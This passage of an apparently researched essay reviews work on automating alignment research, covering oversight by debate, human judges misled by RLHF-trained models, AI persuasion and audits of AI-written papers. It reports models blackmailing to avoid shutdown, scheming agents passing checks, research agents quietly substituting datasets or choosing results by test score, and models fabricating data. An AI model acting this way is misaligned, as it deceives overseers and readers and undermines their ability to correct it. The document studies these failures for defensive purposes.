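One is generalisation, which means training an agent on tasks that people can grade and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. For example, a laboratory might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People can't grade such designs reliably, so the laboratory instead trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks are similar, and an agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

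But the agent has learned how models behave in those tests, so if the tests measure honesty badly, it has become good at predicting a bad measurement. The laboratory also can't find out whether the skill has carried over without grading the agent's designs, which it couldn't do in the first place.

Carlsmith suggests gathering indirect evidence from tasks of increasing difficulty. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would give them some reason to trust it on level 3. That reason would be stronger if researchers understood why skills carry over, but they don't yet have a theory that reliably predicts whether they will. The method also fails with a scheming agent, which could do honest work at the levels that people check.

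Models already write well, even though writing has no clear-cut right answers, and this is one reason some people in the industry expect that training on a growing number of verifiable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train models on reliable feedback about it. Success with writing is therefore little evidence that models will do well on tasks where the feedback is wrong.

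The other remedy is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Many of these methods divide a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person may need to examine only the step on which they disagree. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would always be enough. He doesn't think that smaller tasks or AI debates would do much to help a large team of untrained online workers assess a new result in string theory. But he adds that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, whose work should be much easier to oversee than a superintelligence's.

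One of two unsolved problems that Bowkis and colleagues point to is that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. To assess agent N+1, a person might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different model, one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could disagree about this as much as they did about the original question. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

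The other is combining the answers. Debate works best on a chain of deductions, where a single false step is enough to reject the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Ten people could each judge one of the ten papers perfectly, and the laboratory would still arrive at 0.0004 percent if it multiplied their answers as though they were independent.

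One research idea from Bowkis and colleagues would reduce the number of papers to combine. An agent would write a few new papers capturing the findings of a large body of research, and would score higher the better another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read all of the new papers. However, if the original papers shared a false assumption, a good summary would reproduce their false conclusions, so this method would do more to reduce the amount of reading than to address correlated errors.

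Another idea is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This would at least show which errors the second team misses. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ends, because the answers exist but the agents haven't seen them.

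### The case for going ahead

Leike remains optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved during 2025. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges what it does. The first AI might, for instance, tell the model that it is about to be shut down. He calls this a very imperfect measure but the best available. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, a modest amount of extra training almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but his best guess is that this explains only a small part of the improvement.

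He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about the central difficulty. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. He also agrees that automated alignment research is such a task, but for three reasons he doesn't think agents have to master it before they can be useful.

Researchers have found ways to score progress in several areas, including scalable oversight and the behaviour of finished models, and agents can work on improving those scores. In other areas, people could write detailed marking criteria and revise them until they were hard to cheat.

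Second, researchers need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence directly. Leike expects them to be able to read and understand the model's work, since it would be at a human level and in their own field.

Third, a laboratory can compensate for an agent's weaknesses. If an agent is bad at choosing promising projects, the laboratory can have it try a great many and let people sort through the results. The laboratory can also repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Even if people made all the difficult choices themselves, they would get much more done with agents doing all the engineering.

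The third reason is the most vulnerable to the argument about correlation. Repeating an experiment protects against chance results and some coding errors, but if the same model repeats it under the same assumptions, the repetition only adds rows to the table above. A commenter on Leike's essay similarly argues that human research is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field that depended on one model, or several closely related ones, would lose that protection.

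The commenter also doubts that people can keep the difficult choices for themselves. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. A laboratory can't review all of them without losing most of the time it hoped to save. Leike observes that decisions requiring research taste took up only a small fraction of his team's time. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, since deciding that a model is safe to release might take one afternoon.

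His second reason is stronger, at least for now. Researchers who can follow every step of an agent's work are much better placed than a client who doesn't know what he is buying. But they can follow each of ten papers and still combine their results wrongly, and their advantage shrinks as agents become more capable or produce more than anyone can read. Leike accepts that many of today's methods won't work in the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing.

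Others also see real progress but stress how much remains unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, nonetheless describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes, and that problems such as making models robust to deliberate attacks are still not fully solved. Greenblatt thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he has written that serious investment in safety and international coordination could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7 percent.

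In April 2026, Leike wrote that most alignment research isn't very crisp and that judging it takes research taste. Anthropic therefore set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, where a score could measure their progress. If they succeed, people may be able to supervise agents on fuzzier problems. But an unnoticed mistake in this research would be especially harmful, because Anthropic would then use the faulty method to check everything else.

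## Answers that convince: experiments with human judges

Plans to automate alignment research depend on people noticing when an AI's work is wrong. Researchers have measured how well people do this, mostly using questions with known answers. They show a judge an AI's answer, let her accept or reject it, and count how many wrong answers she accepts.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), asking people about every answer would take too long, so developers usually build a reward model to predict what people would approve of. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

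In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

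Training made the evaluators approve more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table covers two versions of the reading task, one with a task-specific reward model and the other with a general reward model.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
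| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes both times, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

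Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right. The language model received only a shortened passage during training, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases the shortened version didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

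Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model and the full passages, and this time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the other two set-ups or the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that we can learn much from Wen's experiment about how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

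They seem right about ordinary training. But the experiment shows how people respond to a model that learned to sound right because its grader couldn't check its answers. Bowkis and colleagues fear a similar result in alignment research, where training would leave in place the errors that reviewers miss. The comparison is imperfect, because an automated researcher can usually see its own data, while Wen's model often had no way to find the right answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often.

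### Persuasion by newer models

Wen's models were small even for 2024. Newer ones can change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or a leading AI model, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

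The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

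| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points, against control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top survey workers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

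The AI almost instantly produced replies of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A laboratory could similarly limit how much its research agents write about each finding, although a short report may leave out evidence that a reader needs.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

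When the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for research, because a laboratory may adopt a method within days of reading about it.

The study didn't test experts reading research in their own field. Its participants gave opinions on policies, and changing such an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. They also had only a chat window, while a scientist can put a paper down, look up its references and rerun its experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among better informed participants (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points), but someone who knows more than most about a policy is still far from being a specialist.

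### What experts catch

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

Suppose reviewers did equally well with 100 research findings, 10 of which were wrong. On average they would reject 4.4 of the wrong findings and 9 of the sound ones. About 6.5 percent of the findings they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10 percent before the review. A review with these error rates would be weak protection, though reviewers might do much better or worse at judging research than at rating lessons.

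Experts agree more on answers than on the reasoning behind them. For *EngTrace* (2025), fifteen engineering experts labelled AI solutions to problems in their own branch of engineering. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.97 on final answers and 0.78 on individual steps. When the same expert labelled a solution twice, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.83. Unlike these engineering problems, a paper arguing that a training method will work on a future model has no final answer to check, so its readers have to rely on their judgement of the steps.

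*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals, and gave an AI the same job. In 13 cases the AI accepted a criticism that both experts who assessed it had rejected. These criticisms used precise technical language, and an AI had written ten of them. In one case the AI judge supported its verdict by citing an impossible confidence interval that it appears to have invented. The experts seem to have resisted wording that convinced the AI, which is a reason not to let AI reviewers replace them. But the experts rejected all 13 criticisms, so these cases can't show how often a false claim convinces both the experts and the AI.

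A direct test would give specialists AI-written research in their own field, containing faults that only the experimenters know about. Each of these studies meets only some of these conditions.

### Two AIs and a judge

A second AI could help the reader by arguing against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Unlike an oracle rewarded only for unread answers, debaters have a reason to persuade, and the proposal relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

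*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the code, and another claims that a certain function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a single step, which depends on a library written by others. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

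In principle, this lets a person judge very long arguments. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is false. If the opponent can always tell which half contains the mistake, twenty rounds of halving will lead to a single step, and the judge only has to check that one.

An early experiment with debate was encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The judges chose the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time with no help and 88 percent after reading a debate. With a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, they scored 78 percent.

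Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive and tested the effect on AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. Someone reading one AI-written paper with no opposing argument is closer to the position of a judge with a lone adviser.

The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, the debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story. In research, the equivalent would be data or experimental records that the judge could trust. A debate over how to interpret an experiment may have no such evidence to settle it.

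Newer results are more mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics outside their expertise, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were stronger models than those in Khan's study, but they had no private text to quote from. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a lone adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

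This success is smaller than it first appears, because there were only two possible answers and 57.6 percent isn't far above guessing. The debate group also started about ten points behind the other group and finished about nine points ahead, so its advantage looks about twice as large when measured by gains rather than final scores. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Combining several judges' weighted votes worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

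AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could have been due to chance. A laboratory that used AI judges to save its researchers' time might therefore lose the benefit of debate.

The way a case is argued can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that it could shift people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right. Training debaters to win could strengthen this effect. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which such training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment they cite, debate training reduced cheating for reward, compared with ordinary training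 on an AI's feedback.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate did best at a given skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate can fail even with a careful judge and a capable, honest debater. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they found in debates between people and call "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know it must contain a mistake, but neither knows where, so the honest one can't direct the judge to it.

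Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A mathematical test can show that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could claim that it has none below some value X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater can't reliably tell which, because that ability would let them factor the number, which is far too hard in practice. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since factoring is a famously hard problem. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they could find no clear difference between the dishonest arguments and honest ones.

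Suppose a safety argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the mistake. If she misses it, she sees 20 correct steps, one debater who trusts the rest and one who doesn't, just as she would if the argument were sound.

She could refuse to accept any argument that is too long to check, but honest arguments can be long too. If she is 99 percent sure of each of 200 steps, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 13 percent. Experts often reach a conclusion quickly by using concepts and instincts built up over years, and explaining these to an outsider can take many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI. A computation that is short for an AI may be too long for it to feasibly write out in a form people can judge.

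Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument in debate only if it is small enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. This puts the prover at a disadvantage when neither AI can find the flaw in a bad argument, because the estimator can give the argument's claims low probabilities and the prover will have no reliable way to show that they are too low.

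The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. An earlier version defined one of its conditions in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and corrected the error. They had an exact mathematical statement to test, which most arguments about AI safety don't provide.

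The remedy also makes the judge reject some sound arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when the claims rest on imprecise human judgement.

An overall safety assessment may well be unstable. In the earlier example of ten papers that share a theory, the decision to deploy depends on how likely the theory is to be false, and experts might not be able to estimate that. If an honest estimator thought the theory doubtful, the laboratory would have to wait for better evidence on the theory, even if the agent was safe.

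## AI-written papers under review: what the finished paper hides

Scientific papers go through peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. Unlike the judge in a debate, these reviewers don't hear from an opponent who has looked for mistakes. Several papers written largely by AI passed peer review in 2025.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented case. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes up the results. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average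 threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as they had planned from the start.

Nobody edited the papers, but people picked out the most promising material at each stage. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At that rate, about two of three average submissions would be accepted, so these hand-picked papers did slightly worse than average. The team reviewed the papers themselves and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

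Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, appeared to do better. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* that ICLR workshops accepted three of its four submissions, and later a full-length paper in which people had changed only citations and formatting. The early acceptances were in a track for very short papers, according to AI News (2025). Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) explain in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that human experts had to approve Carl's work at three points before it could continue, so people had more say than those small edits suggest.

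A third system, Intology's Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a major language technology conference that is harder to get into than a workshop. Scientific American notes that people verified Zochi's results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers.

### What an acceptance proves

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give two reasons to put little weight on such acceptances. First, conference reviewing is partly random. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Second, AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each of 20 poor papers has a 10 percent chance of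 acceptance, the developer has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* is unusually open about failed attempts. Its team gave AI agents four research ideas, and three failed during the work. The fourth became a published paper, and someone who read only that paper would not know about the other three.

Human reviewers also miss a lot even when they read carefully. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, to see which errors they caught and whether training helped. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

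A journal usually asks several people to review a paper, but that only partly solves the problem. If each of three reviewers independently caught a third of the errors, together they would still miss about 30 percent. In practice they would probably miss more, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious faults. Training reviewers doesn't seem to make much difference either. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve error detection.

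These reviewers had a fair chance of catching the errors because the errors were in the text, but some of the most serious faults in AI-written research may not appear in the paper.

### A puzzle with hidden rules

Luo and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, which wrote the workshop paper. They invented a puzzle for the systems to work on, because the systems' language models might have seen the answers to a well-known research problem in training.

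Each item in the puzzle is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. One rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. Other rules depend on whether the number of squares is even, or on which shape comes first. Each system had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples, then write a paper about how well the program worked.

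Machine-learning researchers normally divide their examples into three sets. They train the program on one, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set for a single measurement at the end. If they use the test set any earlier, the final score no longer shows how the program would do on new examples.

Luo and colleagues checked for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures of success, and choosing which result to publish by its test score.

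To test how the systems chose datasets, Luo and colleagues made 20, each slightly harder than the last. Each step made the rule more complex, the shapes and colours more varied, or the rows longer. They gave the datasets random five-letter names to hide the order of difficulty. The systems had to choose four after seeing only each dataset's name and best previous score, which they had set higher for the easier datasets.

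Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets in the list in 82.4 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The order was random, so this didn't favour easy datasets. The AI Scientist did favour them, choosing from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1 percent of the time. When it couldn't see the previous scores, that fell to 18.0 percent, which is about what random choice would give. A reader of the resulting paper would see results on four datasets, with no sign that the system had passed over sixteen others.

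### Scores that were too good

To test for leaked data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the answers in the test set between "accept" and "reject". A program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped answer and score only about 80 or 70 percent. A score well above that would suggest that the system had used the test answers.

Neither system did, although Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling in one of its 20 runs, scoring 71 percent against a limit of 70, and The AI Scientist exceeded it in five of 20, reporting a perfect score in three of them. Luo and colleagues examined the code and found that these scores arose because the systems had used only part of the dataset, or had made up a new one and tested the program on that. In one case, Agent Laboratory had logged faster prototyping as the reason.

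Some of the papers didn't mention that the system had substituted a different dataset. Their readers would have assumed that the very high score came from the dataset the system had been told to use. The score came from a real experiment, but on an easier problem.

Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures. They supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, one weighted towards rows with many different shapes and the other towards rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled some rows so that one measure would give a worse score. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less flattering. When they listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist used neither in 16 of its 40 runs and reported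 other measures instead. This looks like carelessness, but it could still mislead a reader comparing two such papers.

### Picking the winner by its test score

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which result to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took five versions of each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores, so the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran each system's own selection procedure on the versions ten times per project, before and after the change.

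| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this shift could be sensible, because a version that does well in validation and badly on the test may have something wrong with it. But that doesn't explain why The AI Scientist chose the version with the worst validation score almost half the time when that version had the best test score.

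This habit can produce a false discovery. Suppose a system tries 20 methods that are all really 70 percent accurate, and measures each on 1,000 test examples. If chance affects each measurement separately, the luckiest method will score about 72.7 percent. If the paper reports only that method, the measurement will be genuine but the improvement won't be real. Even a careful reader won't be able to learn about the other 19 methods from the paper.

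### The same audit with more evidence

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which ones had it. Given only the finished papers, the model was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Given the code and the logs of each step the system took as well, it was right 74 percent of the time.

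The auditor's F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an auditor misses faults or raises false alarms. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5 here. Accuracy improved most for leaked data, from 45.5 to 80 percent, because the code shows which examples a program trained on.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 AI-written papers, 10 of them faulty, and discards every paper the auditor flags. If the auditor reads only the papers, 9.6 percent of those that remain will be faulty, barely below the original 10 percent. If the auditor also has the logs and code, the figure falls to 3.3 percent, but the laboratory will also have discarded 27 of its 90 sound papers. It would do better to have someone check the flagged papers than to discard them.

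The experiment doesn't show how well people would do. The auditor also had an advantage because its instructions described the fault to look for. Luo and colleagues had to insert some faults by hand, including the leaked data, and they altered the logs to match. A fault that arose naturally might be harder to trace.

### What the press made of it

Nihar Shah presented these findings at a conference on research integrity in Vancouver in May 2026. An excerpt from *Science*'s report, reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), describes the systems as making up data and p-hacking (running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome). It adds that the team had already posted these results, so the talk didn't provide evidence from a new experiment.

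NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, which the original paper doesn't show. The paper describes systems that invented a dataset and then ran a real experiment on it.

Whether that counts as fabrication depends on the definition. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a set of research tasks for testing the honesty of AI systems, counts the use of undisclosed outside data as fabrication in at least one of its tasks, whatever the motive. Its tasks can't be completed honestly, so the right response is to admit failure. According to a summary by PulseAugur, seven leading models failed this test in 34.2 percent of 231 runs, and all seven generated data when the necessary data were missing. The problem therefore extends beyond the two systems from 2025.

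Developers of both systems told *Science* that people should oversee the work and not just publish whatever the systems produce. That is good advice, but NDTV notes that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step.

### Readers who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI-written papers to much better qualified readers. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers, had AI agents work on them, and asked researchers who had written the originals to review the results. These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

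One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model designed for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the reviewers' own. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signals existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". The reviewer of the first paper complained that its dense, heavily qualified prose obscured what the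 agent had done.

An expert can find some serious faults in a finished paper that a less specialised reader might miss, particularly poor judgement about what the evidence shows. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed papers for Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI agents, told Science News that technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment".

According to the logs, the agent considered six approaches before reporting the negative result and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its deadline. A failed search is much better evidence after months of work than after one day, but the two can look similar in a paper.

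In the logs, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results to make a paper look better. On five occasions, subordinate agents invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught the problem. Someone reading only the final papers couldn't have known about these errors or that the checks had caught them.

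During the project, the agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Their built-in reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. These rejections therefore don't show that AI could do the reviewing.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or set of tools caused them.

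### What to release with the paper

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-written paper. Many oracle designs aim instead to make the output channel as narrow as possible. A laboratory that let its automated researcher send out only finished papers would give the AI fewer ways to influence people, but would also lose the evidence the auditor needed to do better than chance. Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof contains everything needed to check its theorem.

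Releasing everything isn't enough either. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors missed false claims because the evidence against them, though present in the logs, was scattered across separate experiments. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that records from the start which sources, code and experiments support each conclusion. When they audited its work in three fields, between 3.6 and 16.7 percent of claims (at worst, one in six) didn't match their support. Three comparison systems did worse.

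A scheming AI could also use logs to mislead, by writing reassuring notes about its experiments for an auditor to read. Luo and colleagues accept that some misconduct might never appear in the logs. Auditors can put more trust in what ordinary software records automatically, such as which files a program opened and how often it used the test set, provided that the AI can't edit it. They could check these records without reading the AI's commentary. For the system that tried 20 methods, a count showing 20 uses of the test set would be enough to cast doubt on the 72.7 percent.

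## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: output judged by a score

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to persuade expert readers that their papers were sound. Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 in which agents didn't have to persuade anyone, because software measured how well their methods worked.

### A student better than its teacher

The first experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The weak teacher stands in for the people and the strong student for the AI.

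In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels a set of these pairs, many of them incorrectly. The student, a model about eight times as large, learns from those labels and never sees the correct ones. If it copied the teacher, it would repeat the teacher's mistakes. But it may already know enough about good replies to infer what the labels were meant to capture, and so become more accurate than the teacher.

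The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student's best accuracy is the accuracy it reaches when trained on the correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent and the student's best accuracy is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

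Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23, which would be an accuracy of 64.6 percent in the example. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97, which would be 79.4 percent. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

Each agent had its own workspace and shared findings and code with the others. It sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different but vague starting point, such as changing how much weight the training examples received. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

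The human baseline was modest. The two researchers spent a combined 112 hours tuning existing methods, assuming eight-hour days. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and they used their scores on the test examples to decide which methods to keep. The student never trained on those examples, but Wen and colleagues accept that this selection essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck, since even among twenty equally good methods, one would score highest by chance.

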